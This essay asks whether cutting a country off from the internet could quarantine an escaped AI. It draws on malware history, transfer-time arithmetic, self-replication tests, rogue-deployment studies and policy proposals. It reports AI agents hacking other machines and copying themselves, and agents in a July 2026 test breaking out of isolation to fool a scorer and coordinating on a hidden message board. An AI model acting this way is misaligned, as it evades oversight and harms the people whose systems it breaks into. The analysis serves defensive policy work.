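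In the terms of the 2003 model, registering the address worked like a content filter that covered every connected machine at once and no isolated ones. eWeek's *WannaCry Ransomware Kill Switch Triggered as Exploit Risk Remains* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre soon credited it with preventing more than 100,000 infections. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) gives a figure of 14 to 16 million averted in two weeks, including repeat infections of the same machines. The company ran the address, so it had the best data but also a reason to estimate high.

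Blocking the address that the worm contacted was a mistake, although administrators usually block such addresses because most malware depends on an outside server for its orders. Kryptos Logic suspected that some firewall operators and internet providers had blocked it and exposed machines to the worm. According to the British guidance, which Get Safe Online (2017) republished, administrators should keep the address reachable, and any local server could stand in for the real one if it accepted connections on the usual web port.

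Antiy told isolated networks to set up such a stand-in rather than connect to the internet, and Qihoo 360 gave similar instructions in a guide for the Monday after the attack. An isolated network could therefore stop the worm with only an entry in its own DNS and a simple web server, but its administrators had to hear about the fix and be able to carry it out over a weekend.

Repairing the flaw was harder. Antiy's 2017 handbook on the leaked NSA tools, *关于系统化应对 NSA 网络军火装备的操作手册*, points out that isolated networks have trouble getting patches promptly. Some patches work only after a large earlier update is installed, so administrators had to store that update in advance. Qihoo 360 supplied its repair tools on memory sticks and told people to turn on write protection so the sticks would not pick up infections on the way.

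In a slide deck, Gao (2017), *由高级持续性威胁（APT）引发的防御思考*, Gao Xibao of Antiy blamed some of the damage on "blind confidence" in physically isolated networks and wrote that important networks often lacked security monitoring. Antiy sells monitoring and protection for internal networks, so it had a commercial interest in these conclusions, but the many infected closed networks support them. A country that relied on its border to keep an escaped AI out could neglect its internal defences in the same way.

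Copies of WannaCry remained on computers for years. In one week of February 2022, the Chinese national emergency response centre recorded 3,291 infections at organisations in China, and noted that the worm could not encrypt files on machines with an internet connection. PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there’s an internet outage* warned that an outage could reactivate dormant copies on perhaps hundreds of thousands of computers. A machine infected before MalwareTech registered the address checks it again at every restart. If a government cut its country off, machines there could no longer reach the address, and the worm could spread again among any that were unpatched. A government that ran a national DNS, as Russia does, could prevent this by pointing the address to a domestic server, but officials would have to remember to do so.

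WannaCry's dependence on one address was a quirk of its design, which Kryptos Logic thought was a failed attempt to detect test machines. It was also easy to remove, and by 14 May somebody had done so by altering a few bytes of a copy. Antiy's *关于“魔窟”（WannaCry）勒索蠕虫变种情况的进一步分析* (2017) found that this version could spread but not encrypt anything, because its encryption program was already faulty, and nobody saw it spread widely. There is no reason to expect an escaped AI to stop when it can reach the internet. But the late patching and poor monitoring on closed networks had nothing to do with the address, and they could help any program that got inside.

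### XcodeGhost and the search for a faster download

WannaCry reached closed networks despite their isolation. XcodeGhost spread in 2015 partly because a filtered border made people look for software elsewhere. Developers copied it without knowing, and it was not a worm because it did not copy itself.

Xcode is the program that developers use to build apps for Apple devices. Its installer was nearly 3 gigabytes, and downloads from Apple's servers were often very slow in China. On forums that Chinese developers visited, someone posted links to copies of every version from 6.0 to 7.0, stored on the cloud service of Baidu, a Chinese internet company. These copies contained extra code that Xcode inserted into the apps developers built with it. According to the security company Palo Alto Networks, infected apps passed Apple's checks and reached the official App Store. The apps collected information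 about users' devices and sent it to the attackers' servers, the company said.

Avoiding the unofficial copy meant a slow download. A Chinese blogger quoted by Global Voices wrote that the official download took from ten hours to several dozen, and could break off and start again. He compared foreign downloads at 50 kilobytes a second with 10 megabytes a second on a company's internal network. At those speeds, a 3-gigabyte file would take almost 17 hours from abroad and 5 minutes from inside the company.

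*The Apple App store hack* (Cendrowski, 2015) said the Great Firewall might be at least partly to blame for the hack. Apple's head of marketing, Phil Schiller, said developers had turned to unofficial sites because downloads from American ones took too long, and ITPro's *Apple warns developers to verify XCode* linked the delay to internet controls. The evidence doesn't show how much of the delay came from filtering and how much from distance or congestion. Palo Alto Networks observed that large downloads from Apple could be slow in other countries too. Apple's remedy was to put an official copy of Xcode on Chinese servers, according to AppleInsider.

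A developer in Shanghai who used the unofficial copy of Xcode could have spread the malicious code to people outside China. MacRumors' *What You Need to Know About iOS Malware XcodeGhost* (2015) reported that infected apps were on sale in other countries, including CamCard, a business card scanner available in the United States. The code crossed the border through the App Store, which the Firewall allowed and foreign users trusted.

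The worm model assumes random contact, which describes this kind of spread poorly. One altered file on a popular domestic server reached many developers, each of whom passed the code to every user of their apps. During a full disconnection, people would depend even more on domestic copies of software, so an attacker who altered one could reach much of the country without crossing the border again. A state can reduce this risk by providing official copies and publishing fingerprints to check them against, but it has to do so before the cut.

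### Crossing on a memory stick

Some programs have reached computers that had no network connection. Stuxnet, which security companies discovered in 2010, sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran by changing their pressure and rotor speed. Gao attributes it to the United States and Israel, and estimates that it disabled between 1,000 and 2,000 centrifuges. He lists memory sticks as how it got in, and also guesses that someone may have planted it in person.

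A flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files let Stuxnet start from a memory stick. It then used flaws in Windows printing and file-sharing services to move between machines on the same network. Gao names five Iranian companies among Stuxnet's other targets, including suppliers of industrial automation and centrifuge equipment. Their staff and files probably offered a route into the plant, so the attackers didn't have to rely on a random stick reaching the right building. But they did need years of preparation and detailed knowledge of the target.

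Stuxnet also spread well beyond that target. Security companies found it on tens of thousands of computers, many of them outside Iran, so the air gap around the plant neither kept it out nor confined it.

Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, needed much less knowledge of its victims. It spread over networks through a Windows flaw that Stuxnet later used, and some versions copied themselves onto memory sticks. Cisco reported that Conficker was still spreading between vulnerable machines almost ten years after it appeared. Microsoft had released a fix in 2008, but the worm could survive wherever people had not installed it.

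Even if a government closed every cable and jammed every satellite terminal, people could still carry copies across the border on drives. These hand-carried copies limit how large *f* can be in the delay formula. If they accounted for one part in 10,000 of all cross-border contact, cutting every network link would delay a program that doubled weekly by about 13 weeks. A long cut would probably lead people to carry more drives, which would shorten the delay.

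## What an escaped AI would need from a network

The WannaCry worm took up a few megabytes, so a copy could cross even a poor connection within minutes, and almost any unpatched Windows computer could run it. The weights of a large AI model can fill a terabyte, which is a million megabytes, and ordinary office computers cannot run a model that size. A leak that lets a worm through may therefore be useless to an escaped AI that has to move its weights, but may be enough for one that only has to send small amounts of data.

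To keep running for months, an escaped AI would have to move its weights to new machines, keep its copies in contact, get access to money and services, and find computers able to run the model. National internet isolation affects each of these needs differently.

### Which needs cross the border

An escaped AI's weights have to enter a country only once. Further copies can then spread over the domestic network, which kept running during two of Iran's three national internet shutdowns. A shutdown also keeps the copies inside from being replaced by a retrained model, which would be as large as the old one and would have to enter the same way.

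To coordinate, copies of an escaped AI need to communicate across the border only when copies on both sides have to work together. Copies in one country can coordinate through domestic services, and a copy doesn't have to hear from the others to keep running. Copies with the same weights and instructions would probably behave alike for some time without contact, but they could no longer divide up work or pass on discoveries.

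During a cut, a copy of the AI inside the country loses access to foreign cloud companies, foreign payment services and any money it holds with them. It can still use domestic providers that accept it, and Iranian banking worked throughout the wartime cut. Identity checks would probably be the main obstacle, since banks and hosting companies often require local documents.

An escaped AI would need physical computers, which a network cannot deliver. A terabyte of weights would fill the memory of at least 13 of the 80-gigabyte version of the A100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020, and running the model takes more memory than that. The chips exchange data constantly while the model runs, so operators usually keep them in one building. A copy can therefore run without a cross-border connection, but only in a country that has such machines, and isolated countries differ widely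 in how many they have.

An AI can also act inside a country without a copy there, by sending commands from abroad to a machine in the country and reading the replies. A model writing 75 words a second would produce about 3.6 kilobits a second, less than a modem of the early 1990s could carry. Cutting the last slow link would end this access immediately but would not affect a copy already inside.

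### How long the weights take to move

The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 1 billion bits a second takes 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours. The table compares this with a smaller model of 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and a one-kilobyte message of about 170 words. The smaller model takes up 54 gigabytes when each parameter uses two bytes.

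| Speed of the connection | 1 terabyte of weights | 54 gigabytes of weights | One-kilobyte message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours | 7 minutes | Under 0.01 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 72 minutes | Under 0.01 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 12 hours | Under 0.01 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5 days | Under 0.01 seconds |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 16 months | 0.8 seconds |

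These times assume that nobody else is using the connection and that it never drops, so a real transfer over one connection would take longer. But data could be split across several connections, so a government using the table has to count the total capacity of its leaks as well as the speed of each one.

At 1 megabit per second, a terabyte would take longer to transfer than the 87 days of Iran's wartime cut. At 10 kilobits per second the transfer would be impractical, but a message would still arrive in less than a second. A cut that left only very slow links could therefore stop a large model from moving across the border while still letting copies on both sides exchange messages.

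Iran's wartime cut left at most about 4 per cent of normal traffic, but a national percentage doesn't show how fast any one approved connection was. A company with a steady 10 megabits per second could have received a terabyte in nine days and repeated the transfer eight times before the cut ended. At the price reported for ordinary foreign traffic, 5 cents a gigabyte, each transfer would have cost about $50. Exceptions for business are therefore much more dangerous to a quarantine than a few slow connections that carry only text.

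### Smaller models, early copies and drives

At a speed that would take three months to move a terabyte across the border, the 54-gigabyte model would cross in five days. Storing each parameter in half a byte, which costs some accuracy, would shrink that file to 13.5 gigabytes, which would cross in three hours at 10 megabits per second. The smaller model also fits on one large chip, so many more machines can run it.

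Smaller models are usually less capable, but developers keep improving models of a given size, and many publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that openly available models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025. The estimate depends on the test, and AISI treated eight months as an upper bound.

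If an escaped AI ran on a well-known open model, the largest part of it would already be inside most countries, because people there have downloaded the weights and stored them on local servers. Only the program and instructions that turn the model into an agent would still have to cross the border, and these are tiny by comparison. Closing the border late could do more against a model whose developer had kept its weights private, provided that no copy had already got in.

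People can also carry weights on drives. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket and takes under three hours to fill at 100 megabytes a second. Carrying it across the border in six hours moves the weights at an average of about 370 megabits per second, not counting the time to fill and read the drive. That is much faster than most of the connections in the table. But somebody has to carry the drive and plug it into a machine that can run the model. Stuxnet and Conficker could use almost any Windows computer they reached, but almost none of those computers could run a terabyte model.

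### What the tests of self-copying found

Whether an AI could use these openings depends on skills that researchers have begun to test. AISI's RepliBench has 20 tests of skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet, such as renting a cloud computer or passing a financial service's identity checks. AISI's published trend uses 11 of these tests, which cover four stages: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computers, copying onto them and keeping access to them.

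In AISI's tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. They were best at simplified versions of obtaining money and computers, and worst at copying themselves onto those computers and staying there. AISI concluded that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in order without being noticed. It had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without being told to.

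If a model had an independent 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. The real scores were uneven, so the weakest stage would probably lower that figure. But with ten attempts, the model would have about a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Its chances therefore depend heavily on whether somebody notices the failed attempts, which RepliBench was not designed to measure.

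In May 2026, Palisade Research, a Berkeley group that studies AI risks, tested whether AI agents could spread from one computer to another. In each successful run, an agent broke into another computer, installed a model there with the agent's program and instructions, and started it. The new copy could then do the same to the next computer. The group's paper, *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, 81 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 33 per cent.

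The agents running those two models installed Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because the two models' developers do not publish the weights, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains. Only the Qwen agents copied their own weights. The larger Qwen model, with 122 billion parameters, succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts. A newer one with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 33 per cent, using a single A100. This smaller model corresponds to the table's third column if its weights use two bytes per parameter.

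The difference affects how far a chain could go, because a first agent running on Opus would leave behind copies running on Qwen, which would be much less likely to succeed at the next step. Copies multiply only if each one makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. That takes more than three attempts per copy at a success rate of 33 per cent, about 17 at 6 per cent, and no more than two at 81 per cent.

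Palisade's success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in a year, according to The Decoder. Palisade's public simulator gives a figure of 13,000 copies in 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the website Live in the Future reports, though Palisade stressed that this was a theoretical maximum. Starting from one copy, that would mean doubling about every 53 minutes. To send 54 gigabytes in that time, a copy needs a connection of at least 136 megabits per second, even if breaking in and starting the model take no time. On slower links, the connection would therefore limit the spread before the software did.

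Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports a warning from Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, that it would soon be impossible to shut down a rogue AI because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate* (2026) makes the more modest point that shutting down one machine would not be enough if working copies already existed elsewhere.

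Critics noted that the researchers had deliberately made the target computers vulnerable. An AI outside the laboratory would have to find weak machines, work out which had enough computing power, and get past intrusion defences, which the test lacked. Palisade also told the agents to break in and copy themselves, so its results measure ability and don't show what a model would do unasked. These objections make 81 per cent a poor guide to success on the open internet, but they don't account for the improvement between older and newer models.

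Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about an AI running wild. This difference matters less for national internet isolation. A self-copying agent that a criminal released on other people's servers would also be outside its developer's control, and cutting a country's internet links would affect it in the same way as an AI that had escaped on its own.

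Palisade's copies also crossed national borders. *AI Agents Can Self-Replicate Across Networks* (Basckeira, 2026) describes a run in which an agent based on Qwen moved between servers in Canada, the United States and other countries. The connections were open, so the run shows only that an unfiltered border is no obstacle. Nobody has published a similar test across a filtered border or during a national shutdown.

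### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how an escape might begin in a real company. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

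METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the AI agents it evaluated could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. METR expected agents to be able to make them substantially more robust in the following months, and planned to repeat the evaluation late in 2026.

A rogue AI running on its developer's own computers would not have escaped. In *Landmark new METR report*, a video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) says an agent at Anthropic might be able to take enough computing power unnoticed to run about one copy of a leading model. David Rein, whom METR placed inside Anthropic for three weeks to look for weaknesses, estimated that the company would catch a rogue model within days, or weeks at most, if the model took enough actions to achieve anything serious.

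Moving the weights out would be harder. Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to them, according to Wiblin, and Google DeepMind planned a similar rule. He knew of no such protection at Meta. So at two of the four companies, an agent with one employee's permissions would still have lacked access to the weights, the first thing an escaped AI needs.

The evidence on whether an AI could get money is mixed. AISI found that models did best on simplified tests of obtaining money and computers. But when researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days of internet access and told it to make as much money as possible, it earned nothing in any of four runs. Both results may be right, because a test of opening an account and paying for a server doesn't include the harder job of finding customers. An escaped AI that could not earn money would have to rely on what it had taken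 or use machines without paying, which would give their owners a reason to look for it.

METR needed the companies' cooperation, which may have softened its report. Any of the four could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its conclusions, though it kept control of the final version. Its data came from inside the companies, so they are weak evidence of how an AI would cope on rented or stolen machines abroad without access to an employee's account.

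### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with some of their usual safeguards turned off, on computers that were meant to have no direct internet access. Agents running on these models reached the internet and, without being told to, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been looking for solutions to the test.

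OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give a different motive. They found that many of the agents had an impossible task and that most of the attackers were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and used AI agents to read much of the record, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

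In less than a week, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They divided up work, shared discoveries and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to help the others. They also got in each other's way, and some refused to take part.

This is the best evidence so far that AI agents can coordinate in large numbers without anyone arranging it, and it allows a rough estimate of how much traffic such coordination needs. If each of the 70,000 items had been a one-kilobyte message, they would have totaled 70 megabytes, which a connection of 10 kilobits per second could carry in 16 hours. But many of the items were files, and Cotra notes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the raw record had about 1.2 million entries, most of them small pieces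 of files. At a kilobyte each, these entries would take 11 days to send at that speed, longer than the episode lasted, but only about 27 hours at 100 kilobits per second.

So copies on either side of a nearly closed border could probably agree on a plan over the slowest link in the table, but they would have trouble sharing their tools and results. The agents in July mostly used a server inside OpenAI's network, where the connection was fast. It is unknown whether they would have worked together as well over a link that carried one short message a second.

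The agents did not come close to surviving on their own. Their models ran on computers that OpenAI supplied, and activity dropped after many of the test runs ended on 12 July. OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity on 19 July, and the company then stopped the remaining runs and quarantined the main model's weights. OpenAI did not report in either of its public accounts that an agent had copied weights to an outside machine. On the day they were found, however, agents had gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

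Slow discovery of an escape would matter to a government considering a quarantine. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May one of the company's teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what this meant. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, about eight weeks after the first sighting. A country that waited for the developer's announcement before isolating its network would have given an escaped AI enough time to move a terabyte six times over a 10-megabit-per-second connection.

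Cotra, one of the three investigators, personally forecasts that the leading agents will probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden deployment on an AI company's own machines within six months of the end of August 2026. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. An agent based on an open model could obtain its weights without getting past anyone's two-person rule, but it would still have to find and keep computers of its own.

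## The argument for isolation as quarantine

Iran has closed its border to internet traffic within hours on three occasions, and a government that heard of an escaped AI abroad might be tempted to do the same. The argument is that a closed border, even if it destroyed no copies of the AI, would keep it out or at least delay it while people inside repaired vulnerable machines, checked who was renting powerful computers and prepared to delete any copies that got through. A government can order this without waiting for others to agree. If the rest of the world then did badly, one country would still have clean machines, and its engineers could help everyone else.

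This argument claims less than the idea that isolation would defeat an escaped AI, so it is harder to refute. It still needs seven premises:

1. Someone notices the escape in time.
2. No copy is inside the country yet.
3. The cut is complete enough.
4. The AI has to cross the border to do the harm that the country fears.
5. People can work without their foreign links.
6. People inside the country keep finding and deleting copies.
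7. The government can safely reopen the border.

If each premise had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be about 21 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be 48 per cent. The premises are not really independent, because an early warning makes most of the others more likely to be true. A cut that partly fails may also still provide some useful weeks. But a government that perfected the cut and neglected everything else would gain very little.

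### Noticing the escape and knowing what it is

The AI's developer would probably be the first to notice an escape. Somani and colleagues found that detection depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few independent checks. They also found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

Developers have been improving their alarms since the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an AI monitor at OpenAI will alert staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of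 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time.

A foreign government would learn of an incident later than the developer, as the public did in July. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory incident reporting, but such a law in the United States might not require anyone to warn Brazil.

An advocate of quarantine can reply that the AI also needs time. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape when a capable system is independent but has no spare copies yet and still relies on computers that people can identify. Closing a border during this period could keep the AI out of many countries. Nobody knows how long the period would last, and a company might spend much of it checking for a false alarm.

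Officials would also have to work out that they were dealing with an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. Each time, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through networks worldwide.

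The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to prepare for a conflict with China while seeking its close cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first week could undermine the right response later. Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI set up before any crisis.

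They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical systems and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Closing the national internet border could be another, since it blocks foreign hackers as well as a foreign AI. But a country that disappears from the internet during a crisis may look to its neighbours to be preparing for war, and it will have cut many of the channels it could use to explain itself.

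The exercise is better evidence of how American officials might reason than of which measures would work. Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. After one imaginary week, the organisers also told the players who was responsible, which real investigators might take much longer to find out.

### Whether the country is still clean

Even after an early warning, a government would have trouble finding out whether a copy had already arrived. For a rough estimate, suppose an escaped AI has made *n* copies, each on a suitable machine chosen at random, and a country has a share *q* of the world's suitable machines. The chance that no copy is in that country is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls quickly as *n* grows.

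| Copies made before the cut | Country with 1 per cent of suitable machines | Country with 5 per cent | Country with 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 per cent | 60 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 40 | 67 per cent | 13 per cent | About 0.01 per cent |
| 100 | 37 per cent | 0.6 per cent | Almost zero |

So this premise is much more plausible for a country with little advanced computing than for the United States or China. But an AI would not choose machines at random. If it went where servers were easiest to rent, a country with strict identity checks would have better odds than the table shows.

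The developer or its customers may also have put the weights in the country legally. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so there are more places that could host one, and they are smaller and harder to see. In their main example, a firm licenses a closed model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on leased machines, where the developer has no control over it. The agent then breaks into a few hundred organisations while sending its owner false logs. If that firm were inside the protected country, closing the border would shut the AI in.

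A government could instead always assume that copies of the AI are inside its network. This is safer, but the whole quarantine then depends on finding and deleting them.

### How complete the cut has to be

How long a cut delays an escaped AI depends on how much contact the cut blocks, and a program that searches for gaps may be delayed much less than one that spreads at random. Anyone who doubts that a cut could be tight enough can cite a RAND study of a much larger task, shutting down the internet everywhere. Vermeer's (2025) *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice about an AI that was spreading worldwide and threatened a catastrophe. It covers three ways to shut down the internet and the conditions each would need to work.

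| Target | What would have to be true | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| BGP, the routing protocol | The US government could quickly take control of nearly all the largest backbone providers and halt their routing, and the AI could not set up fast routes through smaller networks | Many of these providers are outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes |
| DNS, the naming system | The US government could shut down all the root servers at once, the AI would depend on names, and stored copies of the naming data would not be enough to replace the servers | A capable AI could use numerical addresses |
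| Exchange points and cables | Nearly all countries would agree, and thousands of people at hundreds of sites would disconnect equipment | Traffic would probably slow down without stopping, because so many other connections exist |

Vermeer thought that acting on DNS might be the easiest of the three methods. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the root servers have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. He concluded that all three methods could hinder or contain the AI but would not remove it. People would have to remove it separately, and coordinate that work without the internet.

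He also examined nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses might damage electronics. He judged that such explosions would do enormous harm, might provoke nuclear retaliation and might not even disable shielded data centres.

Cutting off one country's internet avoids the biggest obstacle to a global shutdown, because a government needs to control only the operators on its own territory. Vermeer left out local measures such as network segmentation, so his doubts about a global shutdown don't settle whether national isolation would work. He mentions only in passing that the United States might isolate itself if all its largest providers withdrew their routes. But he argues that if governments and companies coordinated before a crisis, they could respond quickly at local, regional and national level. He prefers this to a drastic act by one country with worldwide effects.

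Gruetzemacher agrees with Vermeer that a complete global shutdown would be very difficult, and adds that a partial one could still disrupt an AI, though copies would probably keep spreading somewhere. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies, because Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and builds on it, and Vermeer is also one of the four authors of the Robot Insurgency report.

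A cut also has to keep working when its own equipment fails. Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers for AI accidents, modelled on the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. If a breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. Russia's rules for bypassing failed filtering boxes and Iran's accidental reopening in March 2026 show that national filters don't always block traffic when they fail. Iran's fault lasted 40 minutes, long enough to send a 54-gigabyte model five times over a connection of one gigabit per second.

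### Whether the AI has to cross

The argument for quarantine depends on the danger still being outside the country, which is doubtful for an agent built on an open model that people inside have already downloaded. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan, says that people planning for an AI disaster see the many freely downloadable open-weight models as one of the main obstacles to shutting AI down.

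An AI could also harm the country without entering it, for example by disabling foreign ports or the suppliers of the country's medicines. Cutting its internet connection would not protect against this, and would make it harder to arrange replacements.

The premise is much stronger for a large private model, whose weights would still have to enter the country. Quarantine therefore makes most sense against an AI that is hard to move, provided the country has not licensed the same model for its own data centres.

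### Working behind a closed border

Isolation harms the people it is meant to protect, and Iran's losses of tens of millions of dollars a day suggest how much. Gruetzemacher proposes that governments should accept damage from containment only when the damage from the AI would be of roughly the same size. In simplified form, a government should close the border if

p × e × L > C

where *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *L* is the loss if the AI spreads, *e* is the share of that loss that the cut would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the cut. Suppose that a month of isolation costs $1 billion, close to what Iran's direct losses imply, and that the cut would prevent a tenth of a $100 billion loss. The government should then act if the alarm has more than a 10 per cent chance of being real.

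A country that has prepared for isolation can order it on weaker evidence, because a shutdown would do less harm. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to stockpile food and medicine and arrange backup power, so that leaders are less afraid to order a shutdown when they need one.

Isolation might hurt security staff more than shops. According to Ya Libnan, most cybersecurity professionals think that open models will be used for harm and that only AI can counter them. In every run of Smith and colleagues' exercise, some players argued that defenders would need their own AI. In many countries that AI runs in foreign data centres, so cutting the internet connection would take it away from defenders when they needed it most. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* adds that smaller companies are likely to depend on the same few leading models, and quotes a security executive who warns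 that withdrawing one could disrupt work overnight.

Isolation could cut a country's defenders off from the foreign AI services they use. A government could solve this by running capable models domestically before a crisis, or by exempting those services, though an exemption would leave a gap in the quarantine.

Players in one run also worried that the AI would have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials would need a separate system they trusted. A country that organised its response over its domestic network would have the same problem if copies of the AI were already on it.

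### Who could give the order

Iran and Russia have given their authorities sweeping control over networks, and China can inspect traffic at a few gateways. The United States has much weaker powers. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI at short notice. Officials might also struggle to locate it, and in two recent cases on-site generators kept data centres running after they lost grid power. The legal powers to order a network disconnected are unsuitable, untested or both. If companies did not act voluntarily, the government would probably have to go to court.

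Members of Congress have proposed several bills since the July intrusion. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported the first, the AI Kill Switch Act, which has sponsors from both parties. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*. A September bill would have the national standards institute write rules for controlling agents. On 16 September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track another bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. According to ITPro, it could be months before any of the bills becomes law.

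None of this gives officials a way to reach copies that have already left, because a developer's switch works only on systems the developer runs. Colgan and colleagues criticise existing proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. Who should decide is also unsettled. Senator John Kennedy wants companies, not governments, to control the switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) calls it dangerously unclear who may use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

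Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* warns that many US states have emergency laws so broad that a governor can declare an emergency over any man-made threat to life or property, then suspend regulations or take over private property. It calls for objective triggers and limits on the scope and length of such powers. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Iran's wartime internet cut lasted more than four times as long, so a quarantine under a similar rule would need repeated approval while officials were still looking for copies of the AI.

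*The US has drawn up emergency plans*, a post on the blog seemorerocks, reproduces a Newsweek report that the United States has plans for a "black"-level cyberattack, one that could threaten the stability of the government or cripple critical infrastructure. But when players in RAND's exercise wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down compromised systems in 2025, they said the country had not done the thinking needed to write one.

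AI companies are preparing too. OpenAI told Axios that its teams rehearse a range of scenarios without treating them as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment. According to Ya Libnan, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress before they write laws in response to a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that a kill switch has already failed to stop an agent at one startup, which then had to pause its tests.

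### Removing the copies behind the line

The people most able to recognise an escaped AI work for its developer, and closing the country's internet border may cut them off. The government could keep a supervised connection open for them, or obtain what they know before closing the border, including a fingerprint of the weights, the accounts the AI has used and the flaws it exploits. But it has to think of this in the first few hours, while it is also deciding whether to close the border.

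Local investigators would then need access to every place where a copy might be. Police can search a data centre with a warrant, but they cannot visit every home. Gruetzemacher warns that measures such as shutting down data centres rely on the AI needing equipment that the authorities can control, and that a capable system may have spread to household devices.

Vermeer considers a program that would hunt the AI across infected networks and delete it. The hunter could use whole data centres, whereas the escaped AI would have to find computers wherever it could. But the hunter might need as much independence as its target to be effective, so the people who released it might lose control of a second AI. Gruetzemacher thinks hunters would be more useful after containment than during it, because they don't immediately deprive an AI of power, computers or connections. Both treat the idea as speculative.

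Deleting the weights also leaves the software, instructions, stored memories and accounts around the model in place. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that responders cannot assume that replacing a model ends an incident. It recommends checking these other parts too, then rebuilding each part from a clean source that the attacker could not have altered. This would take days of skilled work on each system, and a country with thousands of suspect systems might not have enough people to do it.

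All of this also assumes that the government wants the copies gone, which an outsider cannot take for granted.

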